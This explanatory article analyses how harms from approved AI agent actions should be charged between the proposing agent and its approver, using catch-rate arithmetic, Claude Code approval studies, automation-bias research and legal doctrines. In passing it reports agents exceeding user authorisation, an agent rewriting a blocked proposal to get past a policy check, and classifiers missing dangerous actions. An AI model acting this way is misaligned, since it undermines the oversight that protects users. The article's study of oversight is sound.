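# Assigning errors between an AI agent that proposes and a human who approves

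## The approval step and what an agent's record counts

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that uses software tools to take actions such as running commands, editing files, sending email and making payments. Many agents need approval before they take such actions. The agent, called the proposer, suggests an action, and a person, called the approver, allows or rejects it. The agent carries out the action only if it is approved. In some systems, the approver is an automated checker instead of a person. When an approved action does harm, whoever keeps the agent's reliability record has to decide whether the harm counts against the agent, the approver, both or neither.

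### One approval, from proposal to outcome

Suppose an office agent reads a customer's records, drafts an email answering the customer's question and proposes to send it. The proposal may never reach a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of agent designs, describes an approval gate in which deny rules block some actions outright, allow rules pass the low-risk ones, and a person sees only the rest. According to the paper, the gate filters proposals because people who face too many prompts start to click "approve" by reflex. An error rate computed from what the approver sees is therefore not the agent's error rate over everything it tried to do.

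An interface then displays the proposal, and the approver judges what it shows, which may include the text of the email but not where its contents came from. The approver clicks yes, the email goes out, and the next day the recipient reports that it disclosed information it should not have. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use the email case in *Auditable Agents* to ask how much of such an episode anyone could reconstruct afterwards.

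Agents' records often contain little about the approval step. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has one of the better documented logs. According to Anthropic, it stores an "accept" or "reject" for each permission decision and the source of that decision. With tracing switched on, it also stores the time spent waiting for an answer. If the action runs, another entry records its duration and whether it succeeded. Success means that the tool finished without an error, so the log can record a command that deletes the wrong table as a success. The log omits the text of the command unless an administrator turns it on. Codex, OpenAI's rival product, can export prompts, approvals and results, but OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* page lists the whole export as off by default.

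When a Claude Code user picks "don't ask again" in an interactive session, the log records that choice once and labels later actions under the same rule "config". That label also covers company policy, inherently safe tools, and permission prompts that failed. One click can authorize hundreds of later actions, and the log does not show which ones.

Retries are also hard to audit. In a fuller version of the email example, the agent first tried to send a different message, a policy check blocked it, the agent rewrote the text, and the person approved the second attempt. Nian and colleagues point out that most traces do not mark retries and approvals as distinct phases, so an auditor cannot tell a clean run from one that got around the policy. Nor can anyone tell whether the agent made one proposal or two, which affects any rate calculated from the record.

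The largest gap concerns rejected proposals, which have no outcomes because the actions never ran. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) explains that a case's outcome is revealed only if the case is accepted. A lender, for example, never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) adds examples from admissions, health care and criminal justice, and notes that the decision-maker cannot calculate a loss for the rejected cases. The problem is harder when the decision-maker knows things that the record does not contain, which *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) illustrates with a judge. Similarly, when an approver rejects an email because the client changed firms last week, the record shows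 only "reject", without the reason.

Rejected proposals are probably a little easier to judge from agent logs than from loan files, because a reader can often tell that a rejected command would have done harm, such as wiping a disk. But this requires the text of the command, which the default settings leave out. Reading the text also does not help much with the email, where the harm depends on who was entitled to know what.

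### Four cases and three rates

Three rates describe the whole arrangement, all of them counted over the proposals that reach the approver:

- The bad-proposal rate, *p*, is the share of all proposals that would do harm if carried out.
- The catch rate, *d*, is the share of bad proposals that the approver rejects.
- The false-rejection rate, *f*, is the share of good proposals that the approver rejects.

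Every proposal is good or bad, and the approver either approves or rejects it. That gives four cases, whose shares add up to 1:

| | Approver approves | Approver rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Bad proposal** | escaped error: *p*(1−*d*) | caught error: *pd* |
| **Good proposal** | useful work: (1−*p*)(1−*f*) | false rejection: (1−*p*)*f* |

An escaped error is a bad proposal that the approver let through and the agent carried out. If a fraction *p* of proposals is bad and the approver misses a fraction 1−*d* of those, escaped errors make up *p*(1−*d*) of all proposals. An ordinary log gives only the total numbers of approved and rejected proposals, plus any harms that somebody noticed and traced back. It does not separate caught errors from false rejections.

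The formula *p*(1−*d*) assumes that an approved action runs, and runs as displayed. *DelegationBench* (2026), a benchmark of when agents should ask before acting, tested something close to this. Whenever an agent stopped to ask, the experimenters replied with a fixed approval. Depending on the model, the agents then acted in 66.7% to 100% of cases; in the rest they did something else, such as asking again. When they did act, they seem to have done what they proposed, since human auditors checked 40 of the resulting tool calls and judged them all equivalent to the original proposal. So the formula is a fair approximation, though it may somewhat overstate escaped errors for agents that don't always act after approval.

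Both *d* and *f* depend on how a request is displayed as well as on the person reviewing it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared several displays in a human study. With a conventional prompt, participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests and 91.7% of legitimate ones, which makes *d* 45% and *f* about 8%. With a display designed around the consequences of the action, they approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests and 85.8% of legitimate ones, so *d* rose to about 76%, but *f* also rose, to about 14%. Most of the improvement in *d* came from the extra information. A plain chronological log with the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 39 of 120, and the remaining difference between the two displays could be due to chance. Whoever designs the display therefore influences how many unsafe requests the approver catches.

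### A running example

In this hypothetical example, two offices use the same agent for the same kind of work. In each office the agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are bad, so *p* is 5%. Neither office ever rejects a good proposal (*f* = 0). The offices differ only in their checkers. One has a weak checker with a catch rate (*d*) of 13.6%, and the other has a strong one with a catch rate of 89%. Both rates come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), where the lower one is for human testers and the higher one is for an automated classifier.

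| Expected number per 1,000 proposals | Weak checker | Strong checker |
|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals | 50 | 50 |
| Caught errors | 6.8 | 44.5 |
| Escaped errors | 43.2 | 5.5 |
| Escaped errors as a share of approved actions | 4.35% | 0.58% |

The same agent produces nearly eight times as many harmful actions in the first office as in the second. A manager who looked only at completed actions would conclude that the second office had bought a much better agent.

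Setting *f* to zero simplifies the arithmetic but leaves out good proposals that the approver wrongly rejects. If the weak checker also rejected good proposals at the 8% rate of the conventional prompt above, the rejections would include about 79 good proposals and 6.8 bad ones. Most of the rejections counted as agent errors would then be the approver's mistakes.

### The approver among other user roles

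*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by the role left to the user, who may be a person or another AI system. It defines five roles, ordered from least to most agent autonomy. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares planning and execution with the agent. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent does most of the work. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or other credential, or needs approval for a consequential action. An observer can watch the activity log and press an emergency stop.

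Approval is therefore the fourth level of five. Tight control is the first level, where the agent needs the user's request or approval before it acts at all. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) puts a person who approves every material action at T2, the middle of its five tiers, T0 to T4. Its example is a loan agent that pulls credit data, verifies income and fills in the application, but pauses before each write to the bank's systems.

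The difference affects what a record can contain. If every material action goes to the approver, *p* covers nearly everything the agent does that could cause harm. If the agent chooses when to ask, it can also cause harm through an action it never proposed. That harm fits none of the four cases, because there was no proposal and no approver to share responsibility for it. Feng and colleagues list as open problems how an agent can reliably know when to ask and how to keep users from rubber-stamping, which means approving a proposal without examining it enough to be able to reject it.

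### What reliability scores measure

The most detailed attempt so far to measure agent reliability has no approver in it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields and split reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics between them:

- Consistency: does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions?
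- Robustness: does it hold up when a tool fails, a data format changes or somebody rephrases the instruction?
- Predictability: does its stated confidence match how often it succeeds, and separate its successes from its failures?
- Safety: how often does it break a constraint, and how bad is the result?

Rabanser and colleagues deliberately keep these measures separate from raw success. For outcome consistency, they run each task several times, take the share of successes *s*, and compute (2*s*−1)², averaged over tasks. An agent that succeeds in three runs out of five scores 0.04 on that task, while one that fails all five scores a perfect 1 because its outcome is the same every time. The safety score is 1 minus the product of a violation's probability and its expected severity. They leave it out of the overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe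 in the remaining 1% would look fine on average. They ran 15 models on two benchmarks, one of general assistant tasks and one of simulated customer service, and found only small gains in overall reliability over 24 months of model releases.

When a human approves an agent's proposals, such scores measure only the agent's half of the work. Of the twelve metrics, the closest to *p* is the share of tasks in which the agent violates a constraint. It is an imperfect substitute because it counts tasks, each of which may contain many proposals, because another language model judges the violations, and because the tasks are the benchmark's own. Consistency and predictability may matter indirectly, since an approver who knows that an agent always has trouble with refunds can check refunds more carefully. That seems plausible, but the benchmark runs do not test it.

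The scores don't measure *d*, so the agent in the running example would have the same benchmark result in both offices. Rabanser and colleagues do discuss human review, which they call a "reliability backstop". They say a moderately reliable assistant can be useful because a person filters its output. How far that holds depends on the catch rate. The weak checker approves 43 of the 50 bad proposals.

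Hsu and colleagues draw the stricter conclusion that a benchmark result can contribute to a claim about a working agent but can never replace one. They hold that the claim applies to a specific deployment, with a particular model version, tools, credentials, institution, and degree of human approval. If the approval log shows reflexive acceptance, the claim fails, however good the model is. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, likewise treat human oversight as part of the system under assessment. They ask anyone making a reliability claim to state what counts as a failure, under which operating conditions, and on what evidence. They also warn that a count without recorded exposure is not a rate, so a report of 43 incidents is uninformative unless it also gives the number of proposals, such as 1,000.

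"Reliability" can refer to either of two rates. The rate *p* describes the agent alone, while *p*(1−*d*), the rate customers experience, describes the agent and its approver together.

### Four questions inside the word "blame"

Pan and colleagues give a small example of an approved action going wrong. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, a technician accepts it, and the wrong repair follows, although no single component seems to have failed. Asking who is to blame here combines several questions that have different answers.

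The proposal and the acceptance both caused the harm, in the sense that the wrong repair would not have happened if either had been missing.

Another question is who failed in a duty. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) calls this role-responsibility, meaning the tasks and duties that come with a position. According to the paper, an AI system is neither a legal person nor a moral agent, so it can have tasks but no duties, and only people and organisations can fail in a duty. The technician failed in one if checking the procedure's date was part of the job, but perhaps not if the screen never displayed the date.

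Legal liability determines who pays, and it doesn't always follow from cause or duty. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* treats a causal contribution as necessary for liability. *What's my role?* (2024), which uses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's classification of responsibility, allows for vicarious responsibility without any causal contribution. The second view fits ordinary practice better, since employers regularly pay for what their employees do. Both works also discuss moral responsibility, meaning whether someone deserves blame or praise, which overlaps with duty.

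Neither classification covers whose performance statistic should change. Such a statistic is used for forecasting and for decisions such as how much the agent may do alone or whether an approver needs a better display. It can get worse for an agent that has no duties and owes nobody compensation, and the company that pays the customer may have no such statistic. The difference is clearest when the approver rejects a bad proposal. The proposal harms nobody, so there is no damage to explain or compensate, but it is still evidence about the agent.

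An attribution rule determines whose record an escaped error counts against, and for how much. Depending on the rule, and on whether caught errors count too, the agent in the running example could have 50 errors on its record in each office, 43.2 in one and 5.5 in the other, or none in either.

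## How often human approvers catch bad proposals

In three experiments from 2026, people who approved an AI agent's actions caught between 13.6% and about 76% of the bad ones. The rate varied with who the approvers were, what the prompt displayed and how many prompts they had already answered. Psychologists described most of the likely reasons decades before anyone built such agents.

### Why people accept wrong proposals

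Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion instead of checking it oneself. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to human-factors research in aviation. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their co-authors did some of the early work, in papers such as *Does automation bias decision-making?* The bias has two forms, both described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*: people act on wrong advice, and they overlook problems the system failed to flag.

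Both errors can happen at a single approval prompt. Suppose the office agent proposes an email that contains another customer's address. One approver acts on wrong advice by taking the proposal as a sign that the email is fine. Another would have checked the address if the screen had shown a warning, but there was none. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites similar research in medical imaging, where wrong prompts from detection software made readers miss cancers that they had identified correctly without the software.

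*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which drew on research from aviation, medicine and the military. The review explained both over-reliance on automation and the failure to verify its advice by how people allocate limited attention. That explanation fits coding agents well, because the approver is usually also the user, who wants the task finished. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that this person must pursue a goal, grant permissions, judge the agent's choices and foresee side effects all at once.

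The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in an annotation task. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra work. Rejecting an agent's proposal also takes more work than approving it, since approving takes one click and rejecting often means working out what is wrong and what the agent should do instead.

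Approvers may miss some bad proposals for reasons that have little to do with machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an earlier experiment in which Susanne Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians advice written by humans but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy whichever label it had.

Anchoring is the pull of a suggestion that a person sees before forming a view. Approvers are exposed to it because they always see the agent's suggestion first. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared participants who diagnosed a skin image before seeing the AI's answer with participants who saw the answer first. It classed participants as "deferential" if they were right only on images that the AI also got right. Among primary care physicians who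 read explanations from a language model, seeing the AI's answer first raised the share of deferential participants by 19 percentage points. Among lay people, the average rise was 8.4 points, which could be due to chance. Final accuracy was about the same in either order, so anchoring mostly led people to make the AI's mistakes instead of their own, rather than to make more mistakes.

Approvers become habituated when they see many similar prompts that turn out to be fine. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that some interviewees and survey participants had given up reviewing because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two filters for the same coding agent, one that sends a reviewer five actions a day and one that sends five hundred. Sending more actions may not be safer, because by the three-hundredth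 routine approval a tired reviewer may approve the one malicious action. This argument is based on a model of reviewer fatigue, not on a study of human subjects.

Rare errors also lower vigilance, even when there are few prompts. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. So *d* may fall as *p* falls. Suppose a new version of the office agent makes 25 bad proposals per 1,000 instead of 50. If the approver used to catch half of the 50 but now, after weeks without seeing a bad proposal, catches none of the 25, then 25 bad actions go through either way. A fall from half to none is an extreme assumption, but it shows how a better agent could fail to make the office safer.

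### The Claude Code study

Anthropic published its experiment, the largest of the three, in August 2026, when it announced that "auto mode" would become the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans. In auto mode, a classifier model takes over most of the approver's work, blocking actions it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour, and they worked in a test environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous could run. A planted test like this is called a seeded error.

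The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The running example uses these catch rates. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. At those rates, testers would let through 41.5 of 50 bad proposals early in a session and 47.5 late in one.

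Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. Testers therefore caught 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, about 5%, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, although this is based on only six cases. If a tester had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the combined catch rate would have been 89.6% instead of 89.0%.

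The 13.6% figure may be too high or too low for ordinary work. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so a developer guarding a real production database would probably catch more. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and subtler ones would presumably get past more people. The study doesn't show which effect is larger.

Each tester received only one seeded prompt, so the results cannot show how catch rates vary between individuals. With 1,053 testers, the average is precise to about two percentage points, but it would be the same whether every tester had roughly a one-in-seven chance of noticing or one tester in seven read every prompt and the rest read none. That difference would matter a great deal to anyone keeping records on individual approvers. The fall from 17% to 5% also compares different people, and fast clickers may be over-represented among those who had already answered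 50 prompts. Anthropic does not report how often the testers rejected harmless commands, and a catch rate is hard to interpret without that figure.

Anthropic was also testing its own product while announcing a change to it. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about coding agents, accepted that people tire of confirming actions but noted that the classifier still missed 11%. He also wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

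An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a less favourable figure. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as having the user's consent. It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. The post advised against replacing careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure with auto mode, and the August article still recommends that users review changes to such infrastructure themselves.

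Results from real sessions are consistent with the experiment. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have had riskier work.

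### Reading a 97% approval rate

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic sees this as a sign that many people approve by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The arithmetic supports the second point more than the first. Every rejection is either a caught error or a false rejection, so

approval rate = 1 − *pd* − (1−*p*)*f*.

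An approval rate of 97% means only that the two kinds of rejection add up to 3%. Very different approvers fit that figure:

| Hypothetical approver | *p* | *d* | *f* | Escaped errors per 1,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 3% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Fair checker | 5% | 60% | 0% | 20 |
| Weak checker with some false rejections | 5% | 13.6% | 2.4% | 43.2 |
| Person who rejects 3% at random | 5% | 3% | 3% | 48.5 |

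If *p*, the share of proposals that are bad, is known, the approval rate sets a ceiling on the catch rate. An approver who rejects 3% of proposals when 5% are bad catches at most 60% of the bad ones. If only 1% are bad, the approver could be catching all of them. In the running example, the weak checker approves 99.3% of proposals and the strong one 95.6%. Those rates differ by less than four points, yet nearly eight times as many errors get past the weak checker. The seeded commands that testers approved are therefore better evidence of rubber-stamping than a high approval rate.

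The same users behave differently when Claude presents a plan for a whole task. They reject 39% of plans, which is evidence that they don't simply defer to the agent. Users see a plan once per task, in ordinary language, while they still have a view of what should happen. But 39% is not a catch rate either, since users may reject a harmless plan in favor of another approach.

Permission prompts also cover only part of what an agent does, because many users arrange not to see them. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and Anthropic says this share was growing by about 5 points every five weeks. By its figures, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as allowing anything run through Python. About 62% had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again"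 for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that did not give the user enough information to judge the action. In one of these, the agent asked to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. By this count, review failed more often because users had switched it off than because they read a prompt and misjudged it.

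### Approvals by people who don't program

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without a professional software background. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions covering email, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions. The other 7 overreached by going beyond what the user asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

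In one group, 34 people approved or denied each action. They approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions (40.3%), so they caught about 60%. They also approved 94.1% of the required actions, which means they were telling the two kinds apart.

For a second group of 44, a model passed 8 actions automatically and sent the other 10 to the user. Those 10 included all 7 overreaching actions, so 70% of the prompts these people saw were for overreach, compared with 39% in the first group. This group approved 142 of the 308 overreaching actions, or 46.1%, slightly more than the first group did. It should have caught more if rare errors dull attention. A day of 18 actions is probably too short for vigilance to fade, but the result counts against expecting a filter alone to make users more attentive.

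A third group of 35 people first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about, or 66.8%. With the automatic outcomes included, the rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than asking people about every action did. Yan does not attribute the extra approvals to the rules themselves, because people who chose "never" had removed those actions from the prompts, leaving a different set of decisions. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

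Overreach is a looser standard than harm. In the first group, 30 of 34 people approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Nobody had requested the call, but many people would welcome it. Only 7 of 34 approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Without the airport call, the group's approval rate for overreach drops from 40% to 32%. The user here also has the authority to accept an action after the fact, whereas an employee approving payments for a company may not.

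The three experiments give these rates for the prompts that reached a person:

| Experiment and arrangement | Share of prompts that were bad | Catch rate *d* | False-rejection rate *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary permission prompts | one per session | 13.6% | not reported |
| Yan, every action | 39% | 60% | 6% |
| Yan, after filtering by a model | 70% | 54% | about 11% |
| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, conventional prompt | 50% | 45% | 8% |
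| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, consequence display | 50% | 76% | 14% |

The lowest catch rate comes from the only experiment in which bad proposals were rare. This fits the vigilance explanation, but the experiments also differed in participants, tasks, displays and session length. Bad proposals are rare in practice too, so a company that uses a catch rate from an experiment where they were common may well overestimate how many its own approvers catch.

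### Physicians given wrong advice

Researchers have tested experts far more thoroughly in medicine than in software. The medical studies measure whether a person reaches the right diagnosis, which is not quite the same as rejecting an action, but they show how much protection expertise gives.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the drop was smaller, from 82.3% to 45.5%. The system was simulated, and the review warns against applying the figures directly to practice.

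Training in how AI fails did not eliminate automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. They scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others.

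The trial's main result is an effect of 14.0 percentage points, although the two groups' averages differ by 11.6. The larger number was adjusted using a statistical model, and the abstract does not name the adjustments. The 11.6-point difference is easier to interpret, but it is an average over six cases, only three of which had flawed advice. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about 23 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger still.

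How the advice looks seems to greatly affect whether people catch its errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone and then see an AI answer with its sources. The AI raised overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was right and the AI wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 64.6% of cases. Physicians who thought none of the citations supported the AI's answer did so in 23 of 25 cases, while those who saw support did so in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small and the physicians were not randomly assigned to convincing citations, but the gap is wide.

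Agents also give reasons for their proposals, and an approver may treat those reasons as evidence. To avoid this problem, Anthropic designed its classifier to see the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision. When a command is too technical for human approvers to understand, they often have only the agent's explanation to rely on.

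Some experts resist wrong AI advice. In the dermatology study by Xu and colleagues, such advice lowered the accuracy of 623 lay people by 14.6 to 21.1 percentage points, depending on the kind of explanation, but barely changed the accuracy of 153 primary care physicians. Medical students deferred more than the physicians did. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* quotes Xu's explanation that an expert can judge the AI's reasons against existing knowledge, whereas a less experienced user treats them as part of the evidence. This is plausible, but the physicians' accuracy also had little room to fall, because without AI their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time.

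*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists read lung slides with AI help. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%), and only 12 readings met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. Although the AI's errors were rare, the pathologists avoided such harm in most cases where it was wrong. They were doing their own specialist work with the slide in front of them, and an approver who has the whole file open and knows the customer may be in a similar position.

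People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is the habit of overriding algorithmic advice even when it is known to be better. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on algorithm aversion found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. In an approval system it would raise *f*, because approvers would reject good proposals on the grounds that a machine made them.

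### What reduces over-acceptance

Approval experiments most clearly support giving approvers better information. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, adding only the exact details of the action to the conventional prompt cut approvals of unsafe requests by about 12 percentage points, more than a third of the reduction from the full consequence display. The median decision took 33.2 seconds with the consequence display, compared with 16.3 seconds with the conventional prompt. If both performed as they did in that study, the consequence display would stop about 15 more of the running example's 50 bad proposals, but it would also take nearly five more hours per 1,000 proposals and wrongly reject about 56 more good ones. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, participants still approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the consequence display, the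 same number as with a plain log.

Showing fewer prompts should help with habituation, and the decline within Claude Code sessions is a good reason to try it. But testers caught only about 17% even early on, so fewer prompts can't be the whole remedy. Standing rules help only when they decide an action without asking the person. In Yan's experiment, a "never" rule for private data would have blocked every overreaching action involving that data and no required ones, but 23 of 35 people chose "ask".

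A second opinion can also help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light with a numerical rating of its advice on each case, averaged from three other language models. The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The paper calls the cues a behavioural nudge, but the traffic light also gave physicians new information about which advice was wrong. The trial therefore doesn't show whether they improved by paying closer attention or by simply relying on the other models.

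Showing approvers arguments for the other side has had more mixed results. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people without specialist knowledge difficult questions and a language model that was right 75% of the time. Reading the model's arguments for both possible answers made participants more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second experiment, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Extra checking can therefore make approvers more confident in a mistaken approval when they can't judge the information they find.

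Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. An approver could similarly write down the expected recipient and amount before seeing a plan or a large payment, but could hardly do this for hundreds of shell commands a day. Mitchell and colleagues propose deliberate pauses at important points, rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and regular practice of the underlying skill. Their position paper draws on earlier research on automation, and they did not test these measures on people approving agents' proposals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias also seems to vary with accountability, which Skitka and colleagues had studied much earlier in flight simulations.

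## Rules for charging an approved error

Charging an error to a party means counting it on that party's record. A company could charge every escaped error to the agent, to the approver, to both in full, to both in fixed shares, or to whichever had the last chance to prevent the harm. It could also stop dividing escaped errors and keep one record of the agent's proposals and another of the approver's judgements.

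Comparing these rules requires a second agent that makes 5 bad proposals per 1,000 instead of 50. If the weak checker still catches 13.6% of them, 4.3 of the 5 get through. The table shows the expected results per 1,000 proposals, assuming the approver could have stopped every bad one.

| Rule | Agent's record, weak checker | Same agent's record, strong checker | Weak checker's record with this agent | Weak checker's record with the better agent |
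|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the proposer | 43.2 | 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Charge the approver | 0 | 0 | 43.2 | 4.3 |
| Charge both in full | 43.2 | 5.5 | 43.2 | 4.3 |
| Split equally | 21.6 | 2.75 | 21.6 | 2.2 |
| Charge the last chance | 0 | 0 | 43.2 | 4.3 |
| Keep two records | 50 bad proposals | 50 bad proposals | caught 13.6%, wrongly rejected 0% | caught 13.6%, wrongly rejected 0% |

### Charging escaped errors to one party or both

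The argument for charging the agent is that the harm starts with its proposal, which its developer can improve. The rule is also easy to apply, because it needs only a list of incidents, and it works when the approver is a customer and nobody keeps a record on them. But the agent's score depends heavily on who checks it. An agent with 200 bad proposals per 1,000 would have 22 errors on its record in the office with the strong checker, while the agent in the running example has 43.2 in the other office. A company that compared the two records would buy the agent that is four times worse.

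The argument for charging the approver is based on authority. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on agents in small and medium-sized companies, argues that agents may carry out tasks but that accountability stays with human roles. For example, an agent may prepare the validation of an invoice, but the finance department owns the payment. Charging the approver gives the customer someone to hold accountable, but it produces poor statistics. The weak checker's errors fall from 43.2 to 4.3 when the company buys a better agent, even though the checking is the same. The agent is never charged with an error, however bad its proposals are, and neither is an approver who rejects everything.

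Charging both the agent and the human in full recognizes that each escaped error needed both a bad proposal and an approval, so neither can clear its record by blaming the other. The two records then contain 86.4 errors for 43.2 harmful actions, which is harmless unless someone adds them together. But because both records contain the same number, a manager can't learn from comparing them whether to replace the agent or improve the checking.

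A fixed split keeps the total correct and avoids an argument over each incident. If the agent's share is *w*, its record is *w* × *p*(1−*d*) and the approver's is (1−*w*) × *p*(1−*d*), so each record still depends on both the agent's error rate *p* and the approver's detection rate *d*. With an even split, the agent is charged with 21.6 errors in one office and 2.75 in the other. It still looks nearly eight times worse where the approver is weak, and that ratio is the same whatever the value of *w*.

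### Last clear chance and comparative fault

Lawyers usually trace the last-chance rule, or doctrine of last clear chance, to *Davies v. Mann*, an English case of 1842. According to a summary in an H2O online casebook, the plaintiff had illegally left a donkey fettered on a public highway, and the defendant's wagon, travelling at a "smartish" pace, ran over it. Under the rule, the driver pays if he could still have avoided the accident, even though the donkey's owner was at fault first.

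The approver decides after the agent has proposed, so this rule usually gives the same result as charging the approver. It usefully directs attention to the last point at which somebody could have stopped the harm. However, the agent acts again after the approval, when it carries out the action. If an email's recipient list changes after approval but before the email is sent, and the agent can see the change, the agent has the last chance. The rule also works oddly with several approvers in a row, because only the last one is charged, however carelessly the earlier ones read.

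American courts largely moved from all-or-nothing rules to proportional ones, and two decisions from 1975 explain why. In *Li v. Yellow Cab Co.*, Nga Li had turned left across oncoming traffic, and a taxi going too fast for the intersection hit her car. The trial court denied her any compensation because she had been negligent herself. This was the old rule of contributory negligence, and last clear chance was an exception that softened it. The Supreme Court of California replaced the rule with comparative negligence, which reduces compensation in proportion to the claimant's fault. It also abolished last clear chance, reasoning that once a court can divide fault, the exception only gives the claimant a windfall.

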